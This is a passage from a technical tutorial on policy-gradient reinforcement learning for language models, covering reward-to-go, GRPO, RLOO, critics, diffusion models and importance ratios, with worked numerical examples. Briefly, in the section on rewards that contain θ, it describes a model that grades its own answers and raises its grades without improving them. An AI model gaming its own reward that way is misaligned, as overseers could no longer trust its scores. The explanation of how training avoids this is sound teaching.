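The sum G_t is the *reward-to-go*. When the only reward is a score on the last token, G_t equals the full return at every token, so using it leaves the gradient estimate unchanged. Using G_t makes a difference when earlier tokens or turns also receive rewards.

Lambert describes this step as removing noise, and it usually does. Shen and colleagues say only that it changes the variance, which is safer because the variance can also rise. In the shaped-reward example from the section on rewards, an initial B immediately earned 2 and a following A earned −2. For the logit of A after B, the full return gives an estimate of −0.5 for BB, and the reward-to-go gives −1.5 for BA; each gives zero for all other trajectories. Both average −0.15, but the reward-to-go raises the variance from 0.053 to 0.203 because it drops the early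 reward, which happened to be a good baseline. Reward-to-go is best combined with a baseline of its own.

By the same proof, an error in estimating how good a turn was makes the gradient noisier but doesn't change its mean, provided the error is fixed before the model writes the turn. Mishra and colleagues argue that in tasks with a reward at every turn, GRPO introduces a bias that grows from turn to turn because it subtracts one average from the total return. This does give a wrong estimate of how good each turn was, but the error they describe consists of past rewards and the value of the current state, which are all fixed before the model writes the turn.

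### What the derivation assumes

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the main assumption, which is that only the policy depends on θ and everything else is treated as constant. In detail, the derivation requires four conditions.

- The starting distribution and the transitions do not contain θ.
- The reward does not contain θ.
- The trajectories come from the current policy.
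- The program can compute log π_θ for every action, along with its derivative.

Ordinary RLHF on single replies meets the condition on the environment exactly, because the prompts come from a fixed list and appending a token involves no parameters.

### When the model is part of its own environment

If the model writes the first token of the example and a copy of itself replies with the second, the reply's probabilities are transition probabilities that depend on θ. The full gradient for the three logits is −0.24, 0.15 and −0.15, but a program that treats the copy as part of the environment computes −0.24 for the first and zero for the rest. In a real network the logits share parameters, so omitting the copy's terms can reverse the sign of a parameter's gradient. If raising some parameter by a small amount w raises the first logit by w and the logit of A after A by 2w, the true slope is −0.24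 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.06, but the program computes −0.24.

Whether the truncation is a mistake depends on what the copy is for. If it stands in for a human user, the developer should leave its terms out of the gradient, since the full gradient would also train the simulated user to be easy to please. If the two copies will work as a team and share one reward, the developer should include them.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained a single model to play both sides of three competitive games, which were noughts and crosses, a small poker game and a negotiation game. One side's return is always minus the other's, so weighting all moves by the first player's return would train the second player to lose. SPIRAL therefore weights each side's log-probabilities by that side's own return. The resulting formula resembles REINFORCE and adds up two gradients, each of which treats the opponent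 as fixed. Liu and colleagues write it as ∇J(θ), but it is not the gradient of the two players' total return, which is zero under every policy and so has zero gradient. A guarantee that J rises therefore does not apply.

They keep a separate baseline for each game and side, because moving first can be an advantage. Without these baselines, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps. Training on the three games with the baselines in place raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0 to 44.5, so the lack of a single objective did not prevent useful learning. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) extends self-play to competitive and collaborative group conversations in which one model plays every participant.

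The starting distribution can also depend on θ. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), the model writes its own prompts and then answers them. Following the full gradient of the answers' expected reward would push the model towards writing prompts that are easy to answer well. The method instead gives the prompt-writing role its own reward and loss.

People can also adapt to a system's reputation. If users hear that a chatbot refuses medical questions and begin to disguise them, the prompts depend on the policy as a whole. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, by contrast, the system's messages change Bob within the trajectory, and ordinary transitions can describe that change. Work on "performative" reinforcement learning, such as *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), studies transitions that depend on the policy.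 The paper's analysis includes an additional error term, which is zero when the transitions don't depend on the policy. A developer who trains on last month's prompts in effect ignores how the prompts depend on the policy.

### Rewards that contain θ, and samples from elsewhere

If the reward contains θ, the product rule adds a term:

∇J(θ) = E[R_θ(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ)] + E[∇R_θ(τ)]

This happens when a model grades its own answers. Imagine a parameter that adds the same amount to every grade and affects nothing else. The original term contributes nothing for it, because the parameter changes no response's probability. The additional term has a slope of 1, so following the full gradient would raise the grades without changing a single answer. Programs avoid this by treating each grade as a plain number, which departs from the true gradient of J but is what the developer wants. (The reference penalty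 contains θ as well, though there the additional term averages to zero.)

The samples must also come from the policy being updated. If they came from a policy that wrote all four responses equally often, the estimates in the table would average −0.2 instead of −0.24, and correcting the difference would require importance ratios.

### When the log-probability is out of reach

Most language models are *autoregressive*, meaning they predict each token using only the text before it. One pass of a finished response through the network gives every token's probability, and adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives log π_θ(y|x) exactly.

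Diffusion language models start with every position in the response masked. At each step, the network predicts a token for every masked position, and the program keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. The tokens of the same response can be revealed in many different orders, and the response's probability is the sum of the probabilities of generating it in each order. If 128 tokens are revealed one at a time, there are about 4 × 10^215 possible orders.

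A diffusion version of the two-token example, in which the program reveals one position at a time in random order, shows the difficulty. With both positions masked, the network gives B a probability of 0.4 in the first position and 0.6 in the second. Once the first position holds B, the second is B with probability 0.75, and once the second holds B, the first is B with probability 0.7. The probability of BB is therefore 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 if the positions are revealed left to right and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 if they are revealed right to left. Each order is used half the time, so the true probability of BB is 0.36.

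The approximation that takes the least compute masks the entire response and predicts all tokens in one pass. The formula in *Diffusion-State Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sums the tokens' separate log-probabilities and averages over random maskings of the prompt. For BB it gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, because it leaves out how one token affects the other. *GDSD* (2026) reports that this approximation does worse than methods based on the *evidence lower bound*, which comes from masking random parts of the finished response and measuring how well the network fills them in. For BB, the bound is the average of the logarithms of 0.30 and 0.42, which corresponds to a probability of 0.355, just below the true 0.36. *LLaDA2.1* (2026) uses such a bound to train a diffusion model with reinforcement learning, and computes it for many blocks of text in parallel to save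 time.

Real systems rarely reveal positions in random order. They usually keep the predictions in which the network is most confident, so a randomly masked response may be a text that the model would never produce during generation. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) criticises both approximations for this reason.

Treating the path, rather than the finished text, as the trajectory avoids the sum over orders. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (Kunde, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the partly masked text and the action as the next, less masked text. The derivation still holds, and the gradient involves only the log-probability of the path the model took. Computing it requires a separate pass through the network for each step, and there are typically between 100 and 1,000 steps. Kunde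 and colleagues therefore compute the gradient only at the steps where the network's predictions are most uncertain.

They also treat the choice of positions as fixed when they differentiate. Raajesh, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models*, object that this choice depends on the network's confidence and so contains θ. This is the same omission as with the copy that replies, but here there is no good reason for it. Kunde and colleagues defend their shortcut by arguing that making a token more probable also makes its position more likely to be chosen again. But Raajesh and colleagues construct a case in which some change to θ improves J while the gradient from the tokens alone is zero in that direction. The rule of always picking the most confident positions has no usable derivative, so their method draws positions at random, favouring more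 confident ones, and adds the log-probability of each draw to the sum.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved by LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion model with eight billion parameters, after training with different estimates. GSM8K and MATH500 test mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP test programming. Responses were 256 tokens long.

| Estimate of the log-probability | GSM8K | MATH500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
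|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 77.2 | 32.4 | 35.5 | 41.2 |
| One pass, response fully masked (d1) | 80.6 | 36.0 | 39.0 | 45.5 |
| Lower and upper bounds (SPG) | 83.9 | 40.0 | 40.6 | 50.6 |
| Actual path, tokens only (StepMerge) | 83.3 | 39.1 | 39.9 | 50.1 |
| Actual path, tokens and positions | 85.9 | 42.2 | 43.1 | 52.8 |

Following the actual path did not improve on the bounds until the positions were included, which suggests that unrealistic masking does less harm than its critics fear. The last two rows differ only in the position term, so the gain of 2.6 to 3.2 points is good evidence that the term matters. The lead over SPG is less certain, since the SPG paper reported 86.1 on GSM8K and Raajesh and colleagues got 83.9 when they ran its code. Their method is also approximate in practice, because it merges 128 steps into 32 groups and evaluates 12 of them.

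### Compared with supervised training

Supervised training on demonstrations follows the gradient

E[Σ_t ∇log π_θ(y_t|x, y_1 ... y_{t−1})], with y from the demonstrations

The policy gradient contains the same derivative, but the model generates the responses, and each one has a weight, which is negative when the response's reward is below the baseline.

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and there is no baseline, the policy gradient equals the supervised gradient on the model's own correct answers, multiplied by the fraction of its answers that are correct. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time therefore contributes very little to the gradient. Because of this similarity to supervised learning, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues argue that the method is reinforcement learning in name only. Their argument is reasonable for any single batch, since the update is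 a weighted supervised update.

Over many updates the two methods lead to different policies. Suppose the demonstrations are half AA and half BB. Supervised training lowers π(A|x) from 0.6 to 0.5 and stops there, because it aims to match the demonstrations. If it also learns the second tokens perfectly, the expected return is 1.5. The policy gradient keeps moving probability from AA to BB, which raises the expected return towards its maximum of 2, because the model writes new responses after each update and BB still earns the higher reward. However, every demonstration of BB moves the first logit in the right direction, whereas REINFORCE has to sample BB before it can learn from its reward.

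## Values, advantages and credit for single tokens

REINFORCE multiplies the derivative for every token in a response by the same number, the return minus a baseline. In the two-token example, AA earns 1, slightly more than the average of 0.9, so both tokens become more likely. But the first A was a poor choice, because responses that begin with B earn more on average. Working out how much each choice contributed to a result is called *credit assignment*.

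### Value, Q and advantage

The *value* V(s) of a state is the expected return from that state if the policy makes all the remaining choices. Q(s, a), which appeared in the policy gradient theorem, is the expected return if the next action is a and the policy makes the choices after that. The *advantage* is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

(A followed by brackets is the advantage, and A alone is still the token.) The two-token example has three states in which the policy makes a choice:

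| State | Value | Token | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.9 | A | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| x | 0.9 | B | 1.5 | +0.6 |
| xA | 0.5 | A | 1 | +0.5 |
| xA | 0.5 | B | 0 | −0.5 |
| xB | 1.5 | A | 0 | −1.5 |
| xB | 1.5 | B | 2 | +0.5 |

These numbers depend on the current policy. If the policy chose A after an initial B 90% of the time, V(xB) would be only 0.2, and A would be the better first token even though the best response is BB.

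When transitions are certain, Q(s_t, a_t) is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, so

A(s_t, a_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

When we add up the advantages of all the tokens in a response, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. The value after the last token is zero, so the advantages sum to R(x, y) − V(x). For AA, the advantages are −0.4 for the first token and +0.5 for the second, which sum to 1 − 0.9 = +0.1.

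This sum would not hold if transitions were random. The can-collecting robot always searches on a high battery, so searching there has an advantage of zero. A shift in which the battery lasts through the first search returns 4, which is 0.45 more than the average of 3.55 entirely because of luck.

Exact advantages make the gradient estimate much less noisy. For the logit of the first token, the estimate is −0.4 × 0.4 = −0.16 after an A and 0.6 × (−0.6) = −0.36 after a B. The mean is still −0.24, but the variance falls from 0.142, with the average reward as the baseline, to 0.0096. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient takes about 17 responses instead of 250. Lambert lists the advantage as the weight with the lowest possible variance. This is nearly right, but 1.1 is again a slightly better baseline than 0.9, and here it would remove the variance entirely.

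### Estimating values with a critic

Nobody knows the exact values for a real language model, so PPO trains a critic to predict them. The critic usually starts as a copy of the reference model or the reward model, with a final layer that outputs one number instead of token probabilities (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, *VinePPO*, 2024). Training reduces the squared difference between the critic's prediction and the return that followed. If half the responses that begin with A earn 1 and half earn 0, the error is smallest when the critic predicts 0.5, the true value.

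Let V̂ be the critic's estimate. Putting it into the formula for the advantage gives the *temporal-difference error*:

δ_t = r_t + V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)

This estimate is available after a single token, but it is wrong if V̂ is wrong. One can instead wait for the actual return and subtract V̂(s_t), which is right on average but noisy. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) blends the two with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, it is

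Â_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + ...

At λ = 0 only the first term is left. At λ = 1 the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the actual return minus V̂(s_t).

Suppose the critic gets V(x) = 0.9 right but estimates V(xA) at 0.8 instead of 0.5. For an initial A, δ_1 is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, while the true advantage is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. The second error δ_2 is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if the response is AA and 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 if it is AB.

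| λ | Estimate in AA | Estimate in AB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |

With λ = 0, a worse critic could reverse the update. If it estimated V(xA) at 1.6 and V(xB) at 1.5, the policy would learn to begin with A. With λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline, so its errors add noise but leave the mean gradient unchanged.

The choice of λ matters more when responses are long. In a 300-token response, only the last temporal-difference error contains the reward. With λ = 0.95, its weight in the first token's advantage is 0.95^299, or about 2 in 10 million, so the credit for early tokens comes almost entirely from the critic. This may be why Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO did worse the more it relied on the critic. λ = 1 worked best for them and for Kazemnejad and colleagues. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the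 gradient is less noisy after pretraining than when training starts from a random policy, so reducing the noise further isn't worth the added bias.

### Other responses as the baseline

The critic for a large model is also a large model, and Kazemnejad and colleagues put the extra memory at 112 gigabytes for a policy with seven billion parameters. RLOO and GRPO avoid the need for a critic by sampling K responses to the same prompt and comparing their rewards.

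RLOO: Â_i = R_i − (average reward of the other K − 1 responses)

GRPO: Â_i = (R_i − average reward of all K responses) / (standard deviation of the K rewards)

Suppose the draws AA, BB, AB and AA receive rewards of 1, 2, 0 and 1. The average reward is 1 and the standard deviation is √((0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4) ≈ 0.71. For BB, RLOO subtracts the average of the other three rewards, (1 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67, from BB's reward of 2.

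| Response | Reward | RLOO | GRPO | Exact advantage, first token | Exact advantage, second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| BB | 2 | +1.33 | +1.41 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| AB | 0 | −1.33 | −1.41 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| AA | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | +0.5 |

Both methods assign each response a single number and apply it to all its tokens. The policy therefore learns nothing from the two AA responses, although each contains one good choice and one bad one.

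If GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, its advantages would be 0, +1, −1 and 0. These are RLOO's advantages multiplied by (K − 1)/K, here 3/4, and a higher learning rate makes up for that factor. The main difference between the two estimates is therefore GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

### Dividing by the standard deviation and by length

When a checker marks each answer 1 or 0, the standard deviation depends only on how many answers in the group are correct. The table compares two groups of eight answers.

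| Correct answers | Correct, undivided | Wrong, undivided | Correct, GRPO | Wrong, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The division doubles the advantages in the evenly split group and triples them in the other. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) calls this a difficulty bias, because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never gets right. The evenly split group still has more influence, but the division reduces its relative lead. Ignoring signs, GRPO's advantages add up to 8 in that group and 5.3 in the other, against 4 and 1.75 without the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, therefore overstates the bias when it describes the formula as loudest for almost unanimous groups and close to a whisper for contested ones.

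*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives how dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards changes the objective when groups are large. If p is the probability of solving a prompt, the undivided version raises the average of p, while GRPO raises the average of 2 arcsin √p. GRPO therefore multiplies the weight of a small gain in p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. Both objectives are highest when the model solves every prompt, so they differ only in which prompts get priority before then. The extra weight is not necessarily a fault. Lambert points out that a hard question with one correct answer in the group may be the most useful one in the batch, and removing the division reduces its weight.

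In very small groups, dividing by the standard deviation can also reverse a preference. When two responses have different rewards, their advantages are +1 and −1, whatever the gap. Suppose responses that begin with A always earn 1, while those that begin with B earn 3 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise. B has the higher average reward, 1.2, but it loses 60% of its comparisons with A, so GRPO with K = 2 would learn to write A. The problem disappears in large groups, where the standard deviation hardly varies from one group to the next.

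GRPO also divides each response's loss by the response's length. Given the same positive advantage, each token of a 100-token correct answer gets four times the weight of a token in a 400-token correct answer, which favours short correct answers. Wrong answers have a negative advantage, and the penalty per token is smaller in a long one, so the policy learns to make its wrong answers longer. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although the PPO formula does not contain it. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where every text has the same length and dividing by it is harmless.

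Their correction, Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), subtracts the group's average reward, omits the standard deviation, and divides by a constant instead of the response's length. They compared it with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition mathematics. Under both methods, responses grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. Dr. GRPO also produced much shorter wrong answers on five benchmarks, without reducing reasoning performance. Some of the growth that people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning therefore came from GRPO's formula.

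*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) finds the effect in GRPO "not very significant", because correct and wrong answers usually contribute about equally in opposite directions. It also notes that high accuracy favours shorter responses and low accuracy favours longer ones, so the size of the effect probably depends on how hard the training questions are.

### Why one score can be enough

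Giving every token in a response equal credit is right on average. With the exact V(x) as the baseline, an initial A gets +0.1 when the response is AA and −0.9 when it is AB. The two responses are equally likely, so the average is −0.4, which is the token's exact advantage.

He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, extend this to cases where tokens have their own true rewards but nobody can observe them. Their Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem states that if a response's score equals the sum of its hidden token rewards, discounted if γ is below 1, then the scores alone give an unbiased estimate of the gradient that the hidden rewards would give. They prove this by reversing the step that dropped earlier rewards, adding them back as a baseline.

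The condition on the sum excludes some methods. If a separate detector penalises errors at particular tokens, the response's score must include those penalties, and He and colleagues recommend adding them to it. The token rewards of *TLCR* replace the score with a different total, so they lead to a different gradient.

The theorem is also weaker in practice than its title suggests. An unbiased estimate is correct only on average over many samples, and in the example the response-level estimate has about 15 times the variance of the estimate with exact advantages. The proof uses exact values for methods with a critic, but a learned critic with λ below 1 introduces the bias described above. He and colleagues also include GRPO, arguing that dividing by a standard deviation only rescales the learning rate. That is true when the whole batch shares one divisor, but GRPO uses a different one for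 each prompt, so the theorem fits RLOO and Dr. GRPO better than GRPO.

Assigning credit to single tokens can therefore speed up learning without changing the gradient that training estimates. He et al. expect PPO with a well-prepared critic to have an advantage over GRPO and RLOO, because a baseline computed at each token reduces noise in the estimate more.

GRPO gives every token in a response equal credit because it uses the value of the prompt as the baseline for every token. Mishra and colleagues regard equal credit as GRPO's central failure, because when a response succeeds thanks to one good step, GRPO reinforces the filler just as strongly. They attribute equal credit to the reward arriving only at the end, but the tokens in the two-token example have different advantages even though it also has only a final reward.

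They also measured gradients while training Nemotron-4B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with groups of two, four and eight responses. They made each response's contribution to the gradient a row of a matrix and computed the matrix's effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions among the rows. It stayed near 2 for every group size, which they interpret as each update moving the parameters along only two directions. But an update is the sum of the rows, so it has a single direction under any method. The low rank shows that the responses' contributions overlap heavily, although the model still learned faster with larger groups. The experiment varied only the group size within GRPO, so it cannot show that token-level credit would make the contributions more diverse.

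### Measuring values by restarting

VinePPO, the method of Kazemnejad and colleagues, directly tests whether more accurate credit assignment helps. It keeps PPO but estimates values by sampling instead of using a critic. At the end of each reasoning step, the policy samples nine continuations of the text so far, and their average reward is the value at that point. Every token in a step gets the same advantage, which is the value after the step minus the value before it. If three of nine continuations succeed before a step and eight of nine succeed after it, the step's advantage is 5/9, or about +0.56.

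They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and on MATH, a collection of harder competition problems, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both datasets, with a wider lead on MATH. The table compares VinePPO with PPO.

| Compared with PPO | 1.1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
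|---|---|---|
| Time per iteration | Up to 5 times as long | Up to twice as long |
| Steps to reach PPO's best accuracy | 9 times fewer | 2.8 times fewer |
| Total time to reach it | 3.0 times less | 1.51 times less |

All hyperparameters were tuned for PPO, which makes VinePPO's comparison with PPO conservative. Its comparison with GRPO and RLOO is less clear-cut. Every method trained on 64 responses per question, but that count excludes VinePPO's continuations, which add up to about 50 times the text of the solution when it has ten steps. GRPO might also do better with more sampling.

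To see why PPO fell behind, Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the true value of each reasoning step from 256 continuations. They then sampled five possible next steps and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of the training it did little better than chance, even though it scored well on the usual measure, explaining 70 to 90% of the variation in returns. A critic can probably achieve that by predicting which problems are easy, even if it can't distinguish good steps from bad ones. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, where the text is less like the text it was trained on.

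The critic's estimates eventually came within 0.05 of the true value 65% of the time, compared with 70 to 90% for VinePPO. VinePPO's range slightly overstates the accuracy of estimates from nine continuations. If the true value is exactly 0.5, the closest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, and both miss by more than 0.05. The high score must come mainly from steps after which the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Such steps are common, and most steps in the MATH solutions hardly changed the chance of success.

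*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, notes that feeding a text back into a model can give slightly different behaviour from continuing the original computation, so the measured values are unbiased only for the restarting procedure. The amount of computation is a larger obstacle. A solution with ten times as many steps of the same length needs ten times as many restarts, and each continuation is about ten times as long.

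Other researchers are trying to improve the critic instead. *TPPO* (2026) trains the critic to predict values on a log-odds scale and describes several other recent designs, including one that treats value prediction as classification. Huang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Towards Better Training Signal*, report that a modified PPO with a critic and only one response per prompt is competitive with GRPO. This result and the search-agent results of Ren and colleagues, where assigning credit by both turn and token worked better than either alone, suggest that finer credit helps when it is accurate. An inaccurate critic can easily be worse than none, which would explain why Ahmadian and colleagues did better without one.

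### Is GRPO supervised learning under another name?

With GRPO as their example, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues support their charge of reinforcement learning in name only in five steps:

1. Because the state is just the text so far, writing a response amounts to a single choice among all possible responses.
2. The only reward comes at the end, and GRPO gives every token in a response equal credit.
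3. A checker marks each answer right or wrong, so all the correct answers in a group share one positive advantage and all the wrong ones share one negative advantage.
4. The reference penalty has little effect, and the importance ratios mostly stay within the range that GRPO allows, so both the penalty and the clipping can be left out.
5. The remaining update raises the log-probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones.

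They call this last procedure filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that if it works as well as GRPO, the benefit comes from sampling and filtering answers, which draws out abilities the model already has.

To test this, they trained models on fresh samples from the current policy, with equal weights in place of GRPO's advantages. One version used only correct answers, one only wrong answers, and one both. Besides GSM8K, they used Countdown, where the model has to reach a target number by combining three or four numbers with basic arithmetic. The table gives the percentage of test problems that two sizes of Qwen2.5 solved.

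| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.05 | 22.7 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| GRPO without the reference penalty | 55.2 | 42.4 | 76.9 | 70.8 |
| Correct answers only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Wrong answers only | 55.3 | 0 | 76.0 | 0 |
| Correct and wrong answers | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |

The methods score similarly on GSM8K. Even training on wrong answers alone raises the smaller model's score from almost zero to 55%, so much of the gain may come from learning the expected format. Format can have a large effect, as Liu and colleagues found when a prompt template reduced the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 38.2% to zero. Countdown is more informative. On that test, the larger model scored 5.5 points higher with GRPO than with the closest supervised version.

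The supervised versions can also be interpreted as REINFORCE with different baselines. With rewards of 1 and 0, weighting correct answers by +1 and wrong ones by −1 corresponds to a baseline of 0.5, apart from a factor of 2. Using only correct answers corresponds to a baseline of 0, and using only wrong ones to a baseline of 1. By the proof in the previous section, the three baselines give the same mean gradient before any filtering of groups or division by length, and differ only in noise.

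This would explain the Countdown results. The untrained models solve fewer than one problem in a thousand, so a baseline of 1 lowers the probability of almost everything they write, and nearly all the lost probability goes to other wrong answers. A baseline of 0 suits a low success rate, while GRPO's baseline follows the success rate. The correct-only version, which has a baseline of 0, did best on the smaller model, where success never got far above 40%, but fell well behind on the larger model, where success became common.

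The algebra is sound, but it shows that the supervised method with negative examples is a policy gradient method just as much as it shows the reverse. The first step of the argument also does not imply the second, because VinePPO has the same states and the same final reward but gives different reasoning steps different credit.

Results on other models are mixed. On GSM8K, training on both kinds of answer scored 83.7% with DeepSeek-Math-7B and 91.5% with Qwen3-8B, close to GRPO's 82.4% and 92.1%. Samineni and colleagues also tested the GSM8K-trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B on harder problems from MATH, where GRPO scored 34.0%, the supervised version 49.4% and the untrained model 40.8%. They call the difference between the two methods slight, but a 15-point gap is hard to reconcile with the methods being equivalent, even though it favours their simpler one.

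The fourth step drops parts that matter more in other settings. Clipping has an effect only once the policy has moved away from the one that generated the responses, which the next section covers. Removing the reference penalty made little difference in three of the four columns above and helped in the other, but those rewards came from a checker. Liu and colleagues also leave out the penalty because a checker supplies the rewards, and note that a learned reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on.

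The third step usually fails in RLHF too, because a reward model gives graded scores. In the two-token example, a filter that accepts every response with a positive reward keeps AA and BB in equal numbers. This recreates the half-and-half demonstrations of the previous section, so fine-tuning stalls at an expected return of 1.5. The RAFT method uses a stricter filter that keeps only the highest-scoring response in each group, but this discards the information in the rest. Ahmadian and colleagues ran experiments with reward models, and RLOO beat RAFT on every dataset and model they tested.

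Fresh samples matter as well. Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested RestEM, which alternates between collecting correct answers and fine-tuning on them, and it overfitted to its training problems towards the end. RestEM collects new answers less often than the reinforcement learning methods and ignores wrong ones, so the comparison does not separate the effects of these two differences.

Samineni and colleagues also blame equal credit for responses growing longer. When they trained the larger Qwen model on Countdown, its wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, both with GRPO and with the supervised version that used correct and wrong answers. With correct answers only, lengths stayed about the same. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise explains that GRPO favours longer outputs when it trains on wrong answers alone. But equal credit cannot be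 the whole cause, because Dr. GRPO also uses it and largely avoids the problem. Samineni and colleagues describe a response's credit as divided among its tokens, so that each token of a longer response gets less. In the policy gradient, however, every token gets the full advantage unless it is divided by the response's length.

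## Learning from responses sampled by a different policy

The policy gradient formula assumes that the responses come from the policy being updated. In practice, the rollout policy that generated them is nearly always slightly different. Importance ratios can correct for the difference, but the exact correction is so noisy over a long response that practical methods approximate it.

### Why the two policies differ

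Training programs usually generate a large batch of responses and split it into smaller batches for successive updates. Only the first update uses responses from the current policy. Lambert says one to four updates per large batch is typical. Extra hardware can generate more responses at once but cannot shorten the time one long response takes, so developers use it to generate batches large enough for several updates.

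Many systems also generate responses and train the model at the same time on separate processors, because one very long response can otherwise leave most of the hardware idle. The generating processors receive new parameters at intervals, so one version of the model may begin a response and a later version may finish it.

Sampling settings also change the policy. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the token probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. In the two-token example, this raises the probability that the first token is A from 0.6 to 0.69. If the training program doesn't account for the temperature, it computes the wrong probabilities for the rollout policy.

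Finally, the same parameters give different probabilities in different software. One program, built for speed, generates the responses, and another computes the gradients. They add numbers in different orders and often store them with different precision, so their rounding errors differ. The effect is largest in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A rounding difference can change which experts the router picks.

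### The importance ratio of a response

Let μ be the rollout policy. The importance ratio of a response is

ρ(y) = π_θ(y|x) / μ(y|x)

Multiplying each sampled quantity by this ratio turns an average over μ into an average over π_θ, because μ(y|x) × ρ(y) = π_θ(y|x). Both probabilities are products over tokens, so the ratio is too:

ρ(y) = ρ_1 × ρ_2 × ... × ρ_T, where ρ_t = π_θ(y_t|x, y_1 ... y_{t−1}) / μ(y_t|x, y_1 ... y_{t−1})

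If a tool or a user replies along the way, the probabilities of the replies cancel, since they are the same under both policies.

Suppose the rollout policy for the two-token example samples A or B with equal probability at each step. The table shows the gradient estimates for the logit of the first token, with no baseline.

| Response | ρ_1 | ρ_2 | ρ(y) | Estimate | Estimate × ρ(y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
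| AA | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| AB | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| BA | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −1.2 | −1.44 |
| Average | | | | −0.2 | −0.24 |

The ratios recover the true gradient, −0.24. This works only if the rollout policy has some chance of producing every response that the current policy might produce. Some programs never sample unlikely tokens, which can break this condition. If the rollout policy never produced BA, the corrected average with a baseline of 0.9 would be −0.294, and reweighting the other three responses would not reveal the error.

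Length is the bigger problem because token ratios multiply. If every token ratio is 1.001, the ratio of a 1,000-token response is 1.001^1,000, or about 2.7. If every token ratio is 1.01, it is about 21,000. Response ratios average exactly 1 under the rollout policy, so the probability of a ratio that large is at most about 1 in 21,000. A batch of 1,000 responses will probably contain none, but if one does appear, it will outweigh all the others.

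Token ratios above and below 1 partly cancel when multiplied. For example, the product of 500 ratios of 1.01 and 500 of 0.99 is about 0.95. But an update with a single positive advantage for the whole response pushes up the probability of every token in it, so the deviations may not cancel.

### Correcting one token at a time

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, explain why correcting each token separately can work. Write each token ratio as ρ_t = 1 + δ_t, where δ_t is small. Multiplying out the product gives

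ρ(y) = 1 + Σ_t δ_t + (products of two or more δ's) ≈ 1 + Σ_t δ_t

This is a first-order approximation. For 1,000 tokens that each have a ratio of 1.001, it gives 2 when the exact product is about 2.7, which is a tolerable error. If each ratio is 1.01, it gives 11 when the exact product is about 21,000.

Apart from a term that does not depend on θ, the approximate objective is the average of R(x, y) Σ_t ρ_t over responses from μ. The derivative of ρ_t is ρ_t ∇log π_θ, so the gradient is

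E[R(x, y) Σ_t ρ_t ∇log π_θ(y_t|x, y_1 ... y_{t−1})], with y from μ
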